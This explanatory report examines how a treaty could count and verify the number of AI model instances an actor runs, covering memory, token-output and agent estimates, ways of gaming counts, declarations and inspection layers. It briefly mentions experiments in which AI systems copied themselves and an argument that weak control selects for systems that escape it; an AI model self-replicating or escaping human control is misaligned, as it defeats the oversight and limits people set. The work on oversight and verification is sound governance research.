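# Verifying how many AI instances an actor is running

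## What counts as a running AI instance

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model many times at once. Each run is an instance, which has its own context (the text it has read and written so far) and continues independently of the others. A company may be running a handful of instances or many thousands, and an outsider cannot tell which by looking at the building. If states or companies agreed to limit how many instances each may run, someone would have to check the numbers. Researchers have developed ways to check agreements on AI, but mostly for limits on training or total computing power. To judge which of these methods could also count instances, one must first decide what counts as an instance.

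Little has been written on why copies should be limited at all. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively argued that society must regulate AI reproduction. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, either one-person-one-vote democracy must change or society must control the production. A basic income requires the same control once claimants can multiply at industrial speed, and a firm that creates digital minds for profit may not care whether their lives go well.

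Some biologists make a similar demand for a different reason. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises an April 2026 paper in PNAS, which argues that the reproduction of AI systems should stay under complete and centralised human control because any weaker control selects for systems that escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that the paper overstates how near this danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cited the precautionary principle and experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, objected on more practical grounds that regulators cannot control replication until they have measurable thresholds for it.

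None of these texts specifies a number of copies, and neither does IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its red line is that no AI system should copy itself without explicit human approval, so it would allow any number of copies that humans approve.

Proposals with numerical limits apply them to computation. Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of AI systems above a threshold of computation but would not limit how many copies of a permitted system anyone runs. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the longer essay *Keep the Future Human*, would also cap running systems. The proposed starting limits are 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) for all the computation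 behind any model output, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the rate at which a system runs. These caps apply to each system, so an actor running a thousand separate systems, each below the caps, would comply. Applying the rule therefore requires a definition of a single system.

### How an operator serves a model

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The operator first loads the model's weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built to do AI arithmetic quickly. One loaded copy of the weights is a replica. A large model does not fit on one chip, so a replica usually spans several. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, a replica takes up 500 gigabytes.

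Requests then arrive as tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of a word) that a language model reads and writes. In a stage called prefill, the accelerators process all of a request's tokens in parallel and store the results in a KV cache. Each instance has its own cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the earlier context. In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the hardware must reread the weights and that instance's whole cache from memory, then add the new token's entry to the cache. In Epoch AI's example, the cache for 8,000 tokens of context takes up about 280 megabytes, roughly 1/1,800 of the space that the weights occupy, so adding an instance requires far less memory than adding a replica.

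Serving another context also adds little time. The slow part of decoding is reading the weights from memory, so the operator reads them once and uses them for many contexts together, which is called batching. By Epoch AI's idealised formula, a rack of 72 accelerators needs about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user and about 0.92 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 100 users. (Real racks are slower. The benchmark runs to which Epoch AI fitted its model reached about 30% of the rated memory bandwidth.) Once the batch is large enough, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each additional user slows down all the others. The operator can therefore run either fewer fast instances or more slow ones on the same chips.

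An instance does not have to stay on the chips where it started. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in the law article *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation can move between several data centres, even between continents. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers concludes that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's thread of memory, not to the abstract model or any piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates the idea with an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even though machines around the world jointly maintain it. An inspector therefore cannot pick out an instance, or a fixed set of instances, by pointing at a rack.

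Agents further complicate what counts as a running instance. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, uses tools between calls, and often waits for a web page to load, a colleague to reply, or a scheduled time to arrive. During a long wait, the model does no computation for the agent, and the operator can discard the KV cache and rebuild it later from the saved text.

### Four units and four totals

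A company might have one replica that is writing text in 100 contexts at once, each belonging to a different agent. Another 10,000 agents might be dormant, with their instructions and notes stored on a disk until an email or a timer activates them. The company could be said to be running 1, 100 or 10,100 AIs, depending on whether the count is of replicas, active contexts or all agents.

| Unit | Total at noon | What exists physically |
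|---|---|---|
| Loaded replicas | 1 | A large, fixed block of weights in accelerator memory |
| Active contexts | 100 | A KV cache for each, which grows with the text |
| Persistent agents, awake or dormant | 10,100 | Mostly files on ordinary disks |
| Human-worker equivalents | About 660 to 3,000 | Nothing; the figure is a conversion |

For the last row, if each active context yields 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, the company produces 3,500 tokens per second. People type about 52 words a minute and read about 238, or roughly 1.2 and 5.3 tokens per second if a token is three quarters of a word. The company therefore has the equivalent of about 3,000 workers by typing speed, or about 660 by reading speed. One could triple either figure because the machine runs all night, or cut it heavily if the model is poor at its job, since words per minute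 don't measure a worker's value.

Active contexts fit the definition of an instance best. A dormant agent is something that was an instance and can become one again.

A dormant agent may amount to little more than stored data. Cloudflare's *Limits*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-hosting platform, gives the maximum number of concurrent agents per account as "tens of millions". Each agent is a stored-state object of at most 1 gigabyte. It gets 30 seconds of processor time, renewed with each new request, and can wait indefinitely for a language model to respond. The table calls these agents "running", but ten million of them could be waiting at the same moment without a model generating text for any of them. A treaty that capped agents at one million could therefore put a single customer of a hosting service in breach, whether or not that customer owned an accelerator.

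The usual method, tracking AI accelerators, would also miss dormant agents, because they can be kept entirely on ordinary processors and disks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers tracking accelerators but leaves ordinary processors out of its scope.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, writing about legal liability, propose counting whatever pursues a coherent set of goals as one agent, because a penalty only deters something whose goals it frustrates. Their example is a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, which could count as one agent or eighteen. They acknowledge that this boundary is hard to draw. Swarms form and dissolve within minutes, models from different companies work together, and a long-lived agent may have all of its parts replaced. A copy can also carry over the weights alone,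 the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation. The worst problem for an inspector is that nobody can reliably read goals out of weights, and two instances that behave alike may have different goals. The paper's remedy is a registered legal entity run by AIs and owned by identifiable people, which avoids the counting problem. An inspectorate needs a cruder unit that it can observe.

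Which crude unit is right depends on the purpose of the count. Concern about votes or welfare payments suggests counting persistent agents, since an agent can still have a claim while it is dormant. Concern about AI welfare suggests counting active contexts, and perhaps measuring their speed too, because Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one and that subjective time scales with the speed of computation. If the concern is self-copying, even a file of weights that isn't loaded matters. A state that fears a rival's extra labour force will care about human-worker equivalents, even if the conversion is rough.

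### How each definition can be gamed

A limit gives an actor a reason to rearrange its software to lower the total without reducing the work done. It can merge, split, pause or slow down instances, and each unit of counting is vulnerable to a different one of these tactics.

An actor can lower its replica count by merging replicas, without running fewer instances. Two replicas with 50 contexts each can become one replica with 100, which halves the count but leaves 100 instances running. By Epoch AI's formula, the time to write 1,000 tokens rises only from 0.89 to 0.92 seconds. A cap on replicas would start to limit the number of instances only where batches are already so large that adding another context slows down all the others.

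The main problem with counting active contexts is pausing. Agents spend much of their time waiting, so ten can take turns where one ran before, and a snapshot would show only one. Counting every context that wrote a token within the past hour fixes this, but it gives a half-minute chat the same weight as an agent that worked for the full hour. Merging is possible here too, since a single context can carry several jobs one after another, but this lengthens the context and enlarges the cache that the hardware must read for every token.

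An actor can change how fast its instances run by adjusting batch size, without adding chips. If a limit caps the number of instances, the actor can run the permitted number faster and get more work from each. It can also stay within a cap on total output while running twice as many instances at half the speed. A count that omits speed therefore misses much of what the limit was meant to control.

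Splitting one system into several raises an actor's instance count, but it helps the actor wherever a rule limits the size of each system, as Aguirre's cap on the rate of computation does. Two nominally separate halves may each fall below a threshold that the whole would exceed. Splitting would also help before a treaty that set future quotas in proportion to present use.

Persistent agents are the easiest of the four units to redefine. An operator could keep the records of 10,000 agents under one name, and the total would drop to one with no change in what any of them does. Arbel and colleagues cite a claim by the maker of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the model in Epoch AI's example, that K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Whoever writes the declaration could count that swarm as one agent or 101. With human-worker equivalents, the parties would instead dispute the conversion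 rate, and the choice between typing and reading speed alone changes the total more than fourfold.

The loaded replica is the most physical of the four. Its weights fill a known amount of memory, and an operator cannot pause it without unloading it. But the number of loaded replicas is a poor guide to how many instances are at work. The active context is the next most physical, since its cache takes up memory and every token requires memory traffic and arithmetic. Memory use alone is not enough to count active contexts, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a small model with a long context can need about as much memory as a large model with a short one. A workable definition would probably count active contexts over a stated period and specify the model, context length and minimum speed.

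### Prover, verifier and undeclared use

Every scheme for checking how many AI instances an actor is running involves a prover, whose use of AI is in question, and a verifier, such as another state or an international inspectorate, which does the checking. The prover declares what it has and what it runs. The verifier then has to find out whether the declared machines do what the prover says they do, and whether the prover has any undeclared machines.

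*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats checking declared work and finding undeclared computing power as separate goals, and shows that some rules need only one of them. To enforce a cap on how much computing power an actor may own, the verifier can take the declared total and look for large undeclared clusters, without checking what the declared chips are doing. A rule that a company must run the model it claims to run, and not a cheaper one, needs only a check on the declared work.

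A cap on instances allows neither shortcut. The same rack can hold ten contexts or several hundred, so a verifier who knows every chip the prover owns still can't tell from that alone how many instances are running. And a perfect count of the instances on declared racks would miss any in an undeclared hall in another province. The company in the example might truthfully declare its one replica and 100 contexts but run 400 more elsewhere, or it might declare 100 contexts on a rack serving 500.

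The two checks still support each other. Arbel and colleagues observe that an AI cannot run without compute. If the verifier knows all of the prover's accelerators, it therefore has an upper limit on the number of active contexts, even if it trusts nothing the prover says about how the accelerators are used. That limit depends on the chips' memory and speed, and on which model they hold.

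## Estimating instances from chips, memory and tokens

A verifier who knows how many accelerators a prover has, or how many tokens they generate, still has to convert that figure into a number of instances by division. The calculation can start from memory, speed or a day's output.

| Starting point | Number of instances |
|---|---|
| Memory | (accelerator memory − memory holding weights) ÷ KV cache per instance |
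| Speed | Tokens per second from all the hardware ÷ tokens per second per instance |
| Daily output | Tokens per day ÷ tokens per instance per day |

The number of instances can be estimated by dividing the actor's total memory or token output by the amount each instance uses. An inspector may be able to measure the total, but the amount per instance depends mostly on the operator, who decides how long the contexts are, how fast the instances run and how often they pause.

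### Dividing the memory

Suppose a server has eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, as NVIDIA's H200 chip has. Suppose also that the model's weights take up 500 GB and each instance's cache takes up 5 GB. The server has 1,128 GB in all. Subtracting the weights leaves 628 GB, which is enough for 125 instances at 5 GB each. A real server would hold somewhat fewer because its software also needs working memory.

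The 500 GB matches Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch AI's example, whose cache grows by about 35 kilobytes with every token. At that rate, 5 GB is enough for a context of roughly 143,000 tokens. The operator can change the answer a great deal on the same eight accelerators:

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Instances |
|---|---|
| 5 GB of cache each | 125 |
| Contexts of 8,000 tokens | About 2,240 |
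| Contexts of 256,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts | 70 |
| Two replicas, 5 GB of cache per instance | 24 |
| 3,000 GB of ordinary memory added for waiting instances | 725, of which 125 can write at once |

Loading a second replica of the model cuts the number of instances by four fifths, because the two sets of weights take up 1,000 of the 1,128 GB and leave only 128 GB for caches. A smaller model would leave more room.

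Adding fast memory raises the number of instances more than proportionally, because the weights are already loaded and all the added memory goes to caches. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two NVIDIA servers running a large Chinese open model for hundreds of simultaneous coding agents. The server with 50% more fast memory kept about 43 million tokens in cache, and the other kept 22 million. The memory formula predicts roughly this. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 800 GB at half a byte each. That leaves about 740 GB on eight chips with 192 GB each, and about 1,500 GB on eight chips with 288 GB each.

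The last row of the table is the most difficult for a verifier because idle caches don't have to stay in an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast, expensive and scarce. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe operators moving caches to the server's ordinary memory and to solid-state disks, which are cheaper, because long agent sessions strain HBM. The server in SemiAnalysis's test had 3 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 600 more caches of 5 GB. The model can't generate text for an instance whose cache has been moved until the operator copies it back, but an agent waiting for a web page doesn't need the model to generate text. If agents spend four fifths of their time waiting, HBM with room for 125 caches can serve about 625 agents in turn.

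SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* also tracks the option of discarding a waiting agent's cache and recomputing it later, which uses computation instead of storage. Because of this option, the memory formula limits how many instances can write at the same moment, but not how many can write within the same hour. A treaty that counts active contexts over a stated period would need the hourly figure.

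Memory capacity is still worth measuring because it is often the first resource that agents run out of. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system can be using little of both its arithmetic capacity and its memory bandwidth because it has no space for more caches. A verifier who looked only at how busy the processors were would wrongly conclude that such a system could run many more instances.

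### Dividing the speed

Instances that fit in memory may run too slowly to be very useful, because a full server has to reread nearly everything in its memory for each new token. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight of them need 29 milliseconds to read 1,125 GB. This limits each of the 125 instances to about 34 tokens per second in theory. Epoch AI found that real benchmark runs achieved 30% of rated bandwidth, which would give each instance about 10 tokens per second.

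Ten tokens per second is faster than people read, but well below the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the slowest acceptable speed. If a treaty counted only instances that ran at 35 or more, none of the instances on this server would count. A minimum speed keeps a verifier from counting trivial instances, but it also lets an operator avoid the count by running instances more slowly.

Software also affects the figure. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple decoding speed for a given batch, which would bring the illustrative server close to 30 tokens per second per instance without any change an inspector could see by walking past the rack.

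On larger systems, total output levels off as simultaneous contexts are added, and the operator can trade the number of instances against their speed almost freely. By Epoch AI's formula, a rack of 72 GB200 chips (NVIDIA accelerators of the Blackwell generation) stops gaining total output at about 870 simultaneous contexts of 8,000 tokens, or about 130 contexts of 25,000 tokens. After fitting the formula to benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated the rack's output at about 400,000 tokens per second for the shorter contexts. That is enough for about 11,400 instances at 35 tokens per second, or 1,000 instances at 400.

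The same trade-off between the number of instances and their speed appears in older forecasts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects a leading company running about a million copies of its best system at 500 words per second each, using 6% of its computing power. At three quarters of a word per token, the same chips could produce the same output as about 19 million instances running at 35 tokens per second.

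Context length matters as much at world scale as on one server. Epoch AI estimated what all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could do with Kimi K2.6, and dividing by 35 tokens per second turns its totals into instances:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | About 570 million |
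| 25,000 | 6 billion | About 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | About 14 million |

The count falls fortyfold between the first row and the last, with no change in the chips or the model.

Instead of using the formula, someone can measure capacity directly by loading a system until it fails. *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions in which each simulated agent reasons, calls tools, waits for them and edits code, with contexts that grow past 100,000 tokens. It measures the most agents a system can run at once while giving each one tokens at a target speed. NVIDIA reported results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model from the memory comparison above, at targets of 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent. According to Wccftech, a hardware news site, a GB300 chip sustained 57.5 agents, compared with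 1.4 for an H200.

At 1.4 agents per chip, eight H200s would run 11 agents. The formula gave 125 instances for the same hardware, but with a model less than two thirds the size and no speed requirement. The comparison also shows that a chip count is of little use without the chip type. A verifier who knew that a prover had 10,000 accelerators, but not which kind, would not know whether the prover could run 14,000 agents or 575,000.

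Short contexts give much higher figures for the same model. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, each user sent 8,000 tokens and received 1,000 back at 27 tokens per second. A GB300 generated 6,182 tokens per second and a GB200 generated 2,189, or about 229 and 81 users per chip. The two chips have similar processors, and SemiAnalysis attributes the gap mainly to the GB300's extra memory, which allows a more efficient way of spreading the model over the rack.

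Measured figures like these are the best basis for a conversion because they come from running the agents. But each figure applies to only one combination of model, chip, software and speed target, so an inspectorate would have to repeat the tests whenever any of the four changed.

### Dividing a day's output

The third route starts from the number of tokens the hardware produced. An instance that writes 35 tokens per second without a break writes about 3 million tokens a day. A million such instances would write 3 trillion tokens a day. But if each instance writes for only a tenth of the time and waits for the rest, the same 3 trillion tokens come from ten million instances. The verifier therefore also needs to know what share of the time instances spend writing, which can't be worked out from the daily total.

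The estimate also depends on which tokens the total includes. An agent that takes fifty steps sends its growing context back to the model fifty times, and most of that text is already in the cache. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, attributed 7.3 trillion tokens to agents and 1.4 trillion to humans. Most of the agents' tokens were context they had already read. Dividing such a total by the speed at which one instance writes tokens would greatly overestimate the number of instances.

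Counting input tokens as output can make the estimate several times too high. Epoch AI cites a total of 1.2 billion tokens per second across Google's platforms, which very likely includes input. Dividing that total by 35 tokens per second per instance gives 34 million instances. If users send 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they get back, only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion are output, and the estimate drops to under 4 million.

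Published hardware figures can mislead in the same way. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* lists 71,955 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user. Dividing the first figure by the second gives more than 1,400 users per chip, about 25 times what AA-AgentPerf found on similar hardware. The most likely explanation is that the 71,955 figure also counts all the cached input.

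### What Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI used token totals to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. Its models and chips are out of date, but the estimate is still a useful example because every step is public.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produced per day, using both hardware and usage. For the hardware estimate, it relied on press reports to put OpenAI's computing power for inference at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit. It assumed that the chips achieved 5% to 30% of their rated arithmetic speed, or about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the hardware could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT handled perhaps 4 billion messages a day at about 4,000 tokens each,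 and use through customers' own software added another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion.

Epoch AI checked this against the around 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed. The comparison is weak support if Google's total included input tokens, which Epoch AI later judged very likely for a similar Google figure.

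Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens make up a human workday. People think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to around 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. Epoch AI did not trust this figure on its own, because a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. In translation it may be worth more, since GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person thinking the text through.

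Epoch AI's alternative conversion uses data from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the 19 trillion tokens correspond to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

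The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so an estimate of this kind could not be used to enforce a cap that fell inside it. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative. A third method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by a guess at that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

The figure of 7 million digital workers measures work in human days, not the number of instances. To estimate instances from the same data, one can divide 19 trillion tokens per day by 86,400 seconds, which gives 220 million tokens per second, and then divide by 35 tokens per second per instance. This gives about 6.3 million contexts writing at any moment, which is close to 7 million only by coincidence. If the instances had run at 100 tokens per second, there would have been 2.2 million of them, but the number of digital workers would have been the same.

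### How many agents the world's chips could run

A year later, Epoch AI estimated capacity directly in agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants, which is close to an active context. Li and Bye started with HBM because its supply limits how many AI accelerators manufacturers can build. They used projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips the industry could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents one such chip can run at once.

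Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run concurrently on frontier models. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound, assuming agents run on cheap models.

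Besides HBM supply, the study used serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of an agent's time. A benchmark requires access to the model, and companies don't publish the size of their best models or how they serve them. The cost method needs neither the model nor those details. If an agent-hour costs a fifth as much as a chip-hour, about five agents must be sharing the chip. However, any error about profit margins directly affects the estimated number of agents.

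Dividing the 1.9 billion agents by the 57.5 agents per chip that NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives about 33 million chips. With that many chips, the range for frontier models works out to between one and five agents per chip. This is only a rough reconstruction, but it suggests that the choice of model alone changes the number of agents per chip by a factor of eleven to almost sixty.

The conversion also changes over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with a new measure of how well each chip serves agents, and found that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) sets out the measure, which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. Epoch AI built it because newer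 chips' inference performance can improve by much more than their rated FLOP per second (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that each unit of computing power could run about 77% more agents at the end of the year than at the beginning. If a treaty had converted a cap on instances into a cap on FLOP per second at the start of the year, a prover could have far exceeded the intended number of instances while staying within the FLOP limit, just by replacing old chips with new ones.

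### Why capacity is not a count

The 7 million figure measures work at one company and draws partly on messages that people sent. The range of 33 to 171 million covers the whole world and describes what chips could do if they ran only agents. The difference between the two estimates therefore shouldn't be read as growth.

Inference uses only part of an actor's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that only about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference, and the rest to training and experiments. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye conservatively assumed that 20% of total computing power would serve paying customers. Applying that share to their range gives 7 to 34 million agents.

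Some chips are not in use. Epoch AI cautions in its data on HBM shipments that shipped chips are not necessarily installed, that some may never be, and that older ones wear out or fall out of use. Li and Bye add that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware in their projection.

A world total is also a poor guide to how many instances any one actor is running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and expects the leading developers to take a much larger share within a few years. A verifier needs a ceiling based on the chips the prover owns or rents, including any rented from a cloud company in another country.

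A capacity estimate is an upper limit only under its assumptions. The illustrative server holds 125 instances at the assumed context length, but the operator could fit 2,240 by shortening the contexts. To set a limit that no operator could exceed, the verifier would have to assume the smallest model that the treaty counts, the shortest context, the lowest speed and the best software available. But that limit may be a hundred times the number of instances that the prover normally runs.

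An upper bound based on chip counts can still settle some cases. If a prover's known chips could hold at most 50,000 instances under the most generous assumptions, and its quota is 100,000, those chips cannot put it over the quota, and the verifier doesn't need to inspect the servers. If the chips could hold 5 million, the prover may be running 60,000 instances or 4 million, so the verifier has to find out what the chips are doing.

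## What states would declare and inspectors could check

The simplest way to learn what a prover's chips are doing is to make the prover report it, then check the report. Arms control has long worked this way. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave each other inventories of their warships, an example cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A ship's tonnage hardly changes from month to month, but the number of instances in a data centre can double within a minute. To support a count of instances, a declaration therefore needs both a list of equipment and a record of what the equipment did.

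### What a declaration would contain

Proposals for the equipment list are well developed. The draft treaty would require each state to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and give the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections of its chips. States would submit the register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations but only five include reports on chip use.

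Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because that many would need two years to reach the treaty's limit on training. The threshold is less effective at limiting instances. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for the weights of Kimi K2.6 and about 156 caches of 5 GB. A thousand such sites could hold 156,000 instances without appearing in the register. The draft treaty forbids networking small stockpiles into a larger cluster, but separate instances don't need a network between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, avoids this problem by treating scattered chips under one entity's control as a single cluster.

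The closest model for the record of use is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that AI companies prove they have moved computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. A company would log each workload's chip-hours, chip type, user and time window. For inference, it would also log the model and the number of tokens, and it would keep customers' use separate from its own. It would publish totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Entries for research jobs would also identify any agents the job started, which could help an inspector see that a hundred sub-agents belong to one swarm.

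Inspectors would need records of rented computing capacity from both the cloud company and its customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to their customers, as a way to enforce American export controls.

| Item | Who already asks for it | What a count would add |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Scher and colleagues | Small sites, added up by operator |
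| Chips by type and serial number | Scher and colleagues | The ordinary memory attached to them, which can hold waiting instances |
| Models served | Dean and Larsen | Size, cache per token and longest context |
| Chip-hours by use | Dean and Larsen | Nothing |
| Tokens | Dean and Larsen | Separate totals for tokens read, reread from cache and written |
| Peak concurrent instances | None of them | The whole item, with a counting period and a minimum speed |
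| Capacity rented to or from others | Avellar and Grunewald, in part | Matching entries from landlord and tenant |

A treaty would limit the peak number of concurrent instances, and the other declared figures help a verifier check that number. Suppose a firm declares that its models wrote 1.2 trillion tokens in two weeks and that it never had more than 20,000 instances active at once. Two weeks is about 1.2 million seconds, so the models wrote about 990,000 tokens per second on average. Even if all 20,000 instances wrote without a break, each would have had to average about 50 tokens per second. If the firm also declares that its instances run at 35 tokens per second, at least one of its figures is wrong. A firm that lowers its token and instance counts by the same proportion would pass this test, so the verifier also needs evidence from outside the declaration.

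The treaty would also have to settle how to treat a company's own use of its models. Dean and Larsen count evaluations, in-house coding agents and rollouts as internal inference. In a rollout, a model in training attempts a task so that the training software can reward good attempts. Each rollout has its own context, so it counts as an instance under the definition used here. A laboratory with few customers may run a great many rollouts, and a declaration limited to customer traffic would omit them all.

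### Whose instances are they?

Suppose a firm from state A rents chips from a cloud company from state B and uses them to run 10,000 instances of its own model. The chips are in a data centre in state C. If A counts whatever its firms run, B counts whatever runs on its firms' chips, and C counts whatever runs in its territory, the three declarations add up to 30,000. If instead A counts what runs in its territory, B counts what its firms run, and C counts what runs on its firms' chips, no state declares any of the 10,000 instances.

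Scher and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for preventing its part of the work. This works for banned research because the permitted amount is zero, so holding three states responsible for the same violation causes no problem. Under a quota, however, exactly one state must count each instance toward its total.

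A workable rule would attribute each instance to whoever controls the serving software. That party decides which model to load and how many contexts to open, and it has the logs. In the example, the 10,000 instances would count towards A's quota. The company from B would report the chips as rented out, and C would report them as hosted. Both would list the same contract number and report no instances of their own. The verifier could then match the three entries.

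If the firm from A instead bought output from a model that the company from B runs, the instances would count towards B's quota, even if people in A wrote every instruction. A could then use more AI labour than its quota allows. A treaty meant to limit each state's AI workforce would have to count these instances towards A's quota, which is harder to check because the seller may know little more about the buyer than an account name.

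Some capacity will have no matching tenant, perhaps because the tenant's state hasn't joined the treaty. The treaty could assume that these chips run as many instances as they can hold and attribute those instances to the chips' owner, which would give owners a reason to name their tenants. The names matter because developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks that follow hardware, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out. A tenant can also spread its rentals over several cloud companies, so an auditor would have to combine the companies' records.

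Baker and colleagues would also use reporting duties to assign blame. A cloud company or host government should notice a violation on its own chips or territory before an international verifier does, so a failure to report it could indicate complicity. That inference is weaker for instance counts, because a cloud company that rents out whole machines knows how many chips a customer has but may be unable to see how many contexts are open on them.

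### Four claims and six layers

Even a complete declaration may be false. Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims, chosen so that if all four are true, the prover must be complying. For the company that declares one replica and 100 active contexts, the claims would be:

1. The declared work took place as described, with that model and those contexts.
2. The declared work is within the rules, so 100 is no more than the quota.
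3. The company's known data centres did no undeclared work, such as running another 400 contexts.
4. The company has no hidden clusters.

For many rules on AI, the second claim is hard to check because someone has to test a model for dangerous abilities. For a cap on instances, checking that claim only requires comparing two numbers, and most of the difficulty is in checking the third and fourth claims.

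A prover who wants to cheat will violate whichever claim the verifier checks least well. If the verifier would catch 95% of false entries but only 30% of hidden sites, the prover will hide a site, and the chance of detection will be about 30%. The prover might also split the extra instances between known racks and a hidden site, running too few in either place to be noticed. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer against such splitting, for example by setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

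The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims alone. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters used together with re-runs of samples of the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance of missing a given violation. If they were independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But one small, loyal team could defeat all three personnel layers together. If those three always succeed or fail as a group, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 6%. If those three are the only layers in place, it is 50%.

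The last case is closest to the present. Baker and colleagues expected that provers could get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a blogger who disclaims expertise, still described the technical tools as not ready to deploy in December 2026.

The framework's scale is also coarse for this purpose, since it covers thousands of high-end chips working for months. Two thousand GB300 chips would be near the bottom of that range, but they could run 115,000 agents at the 57.5 agents per chip that NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

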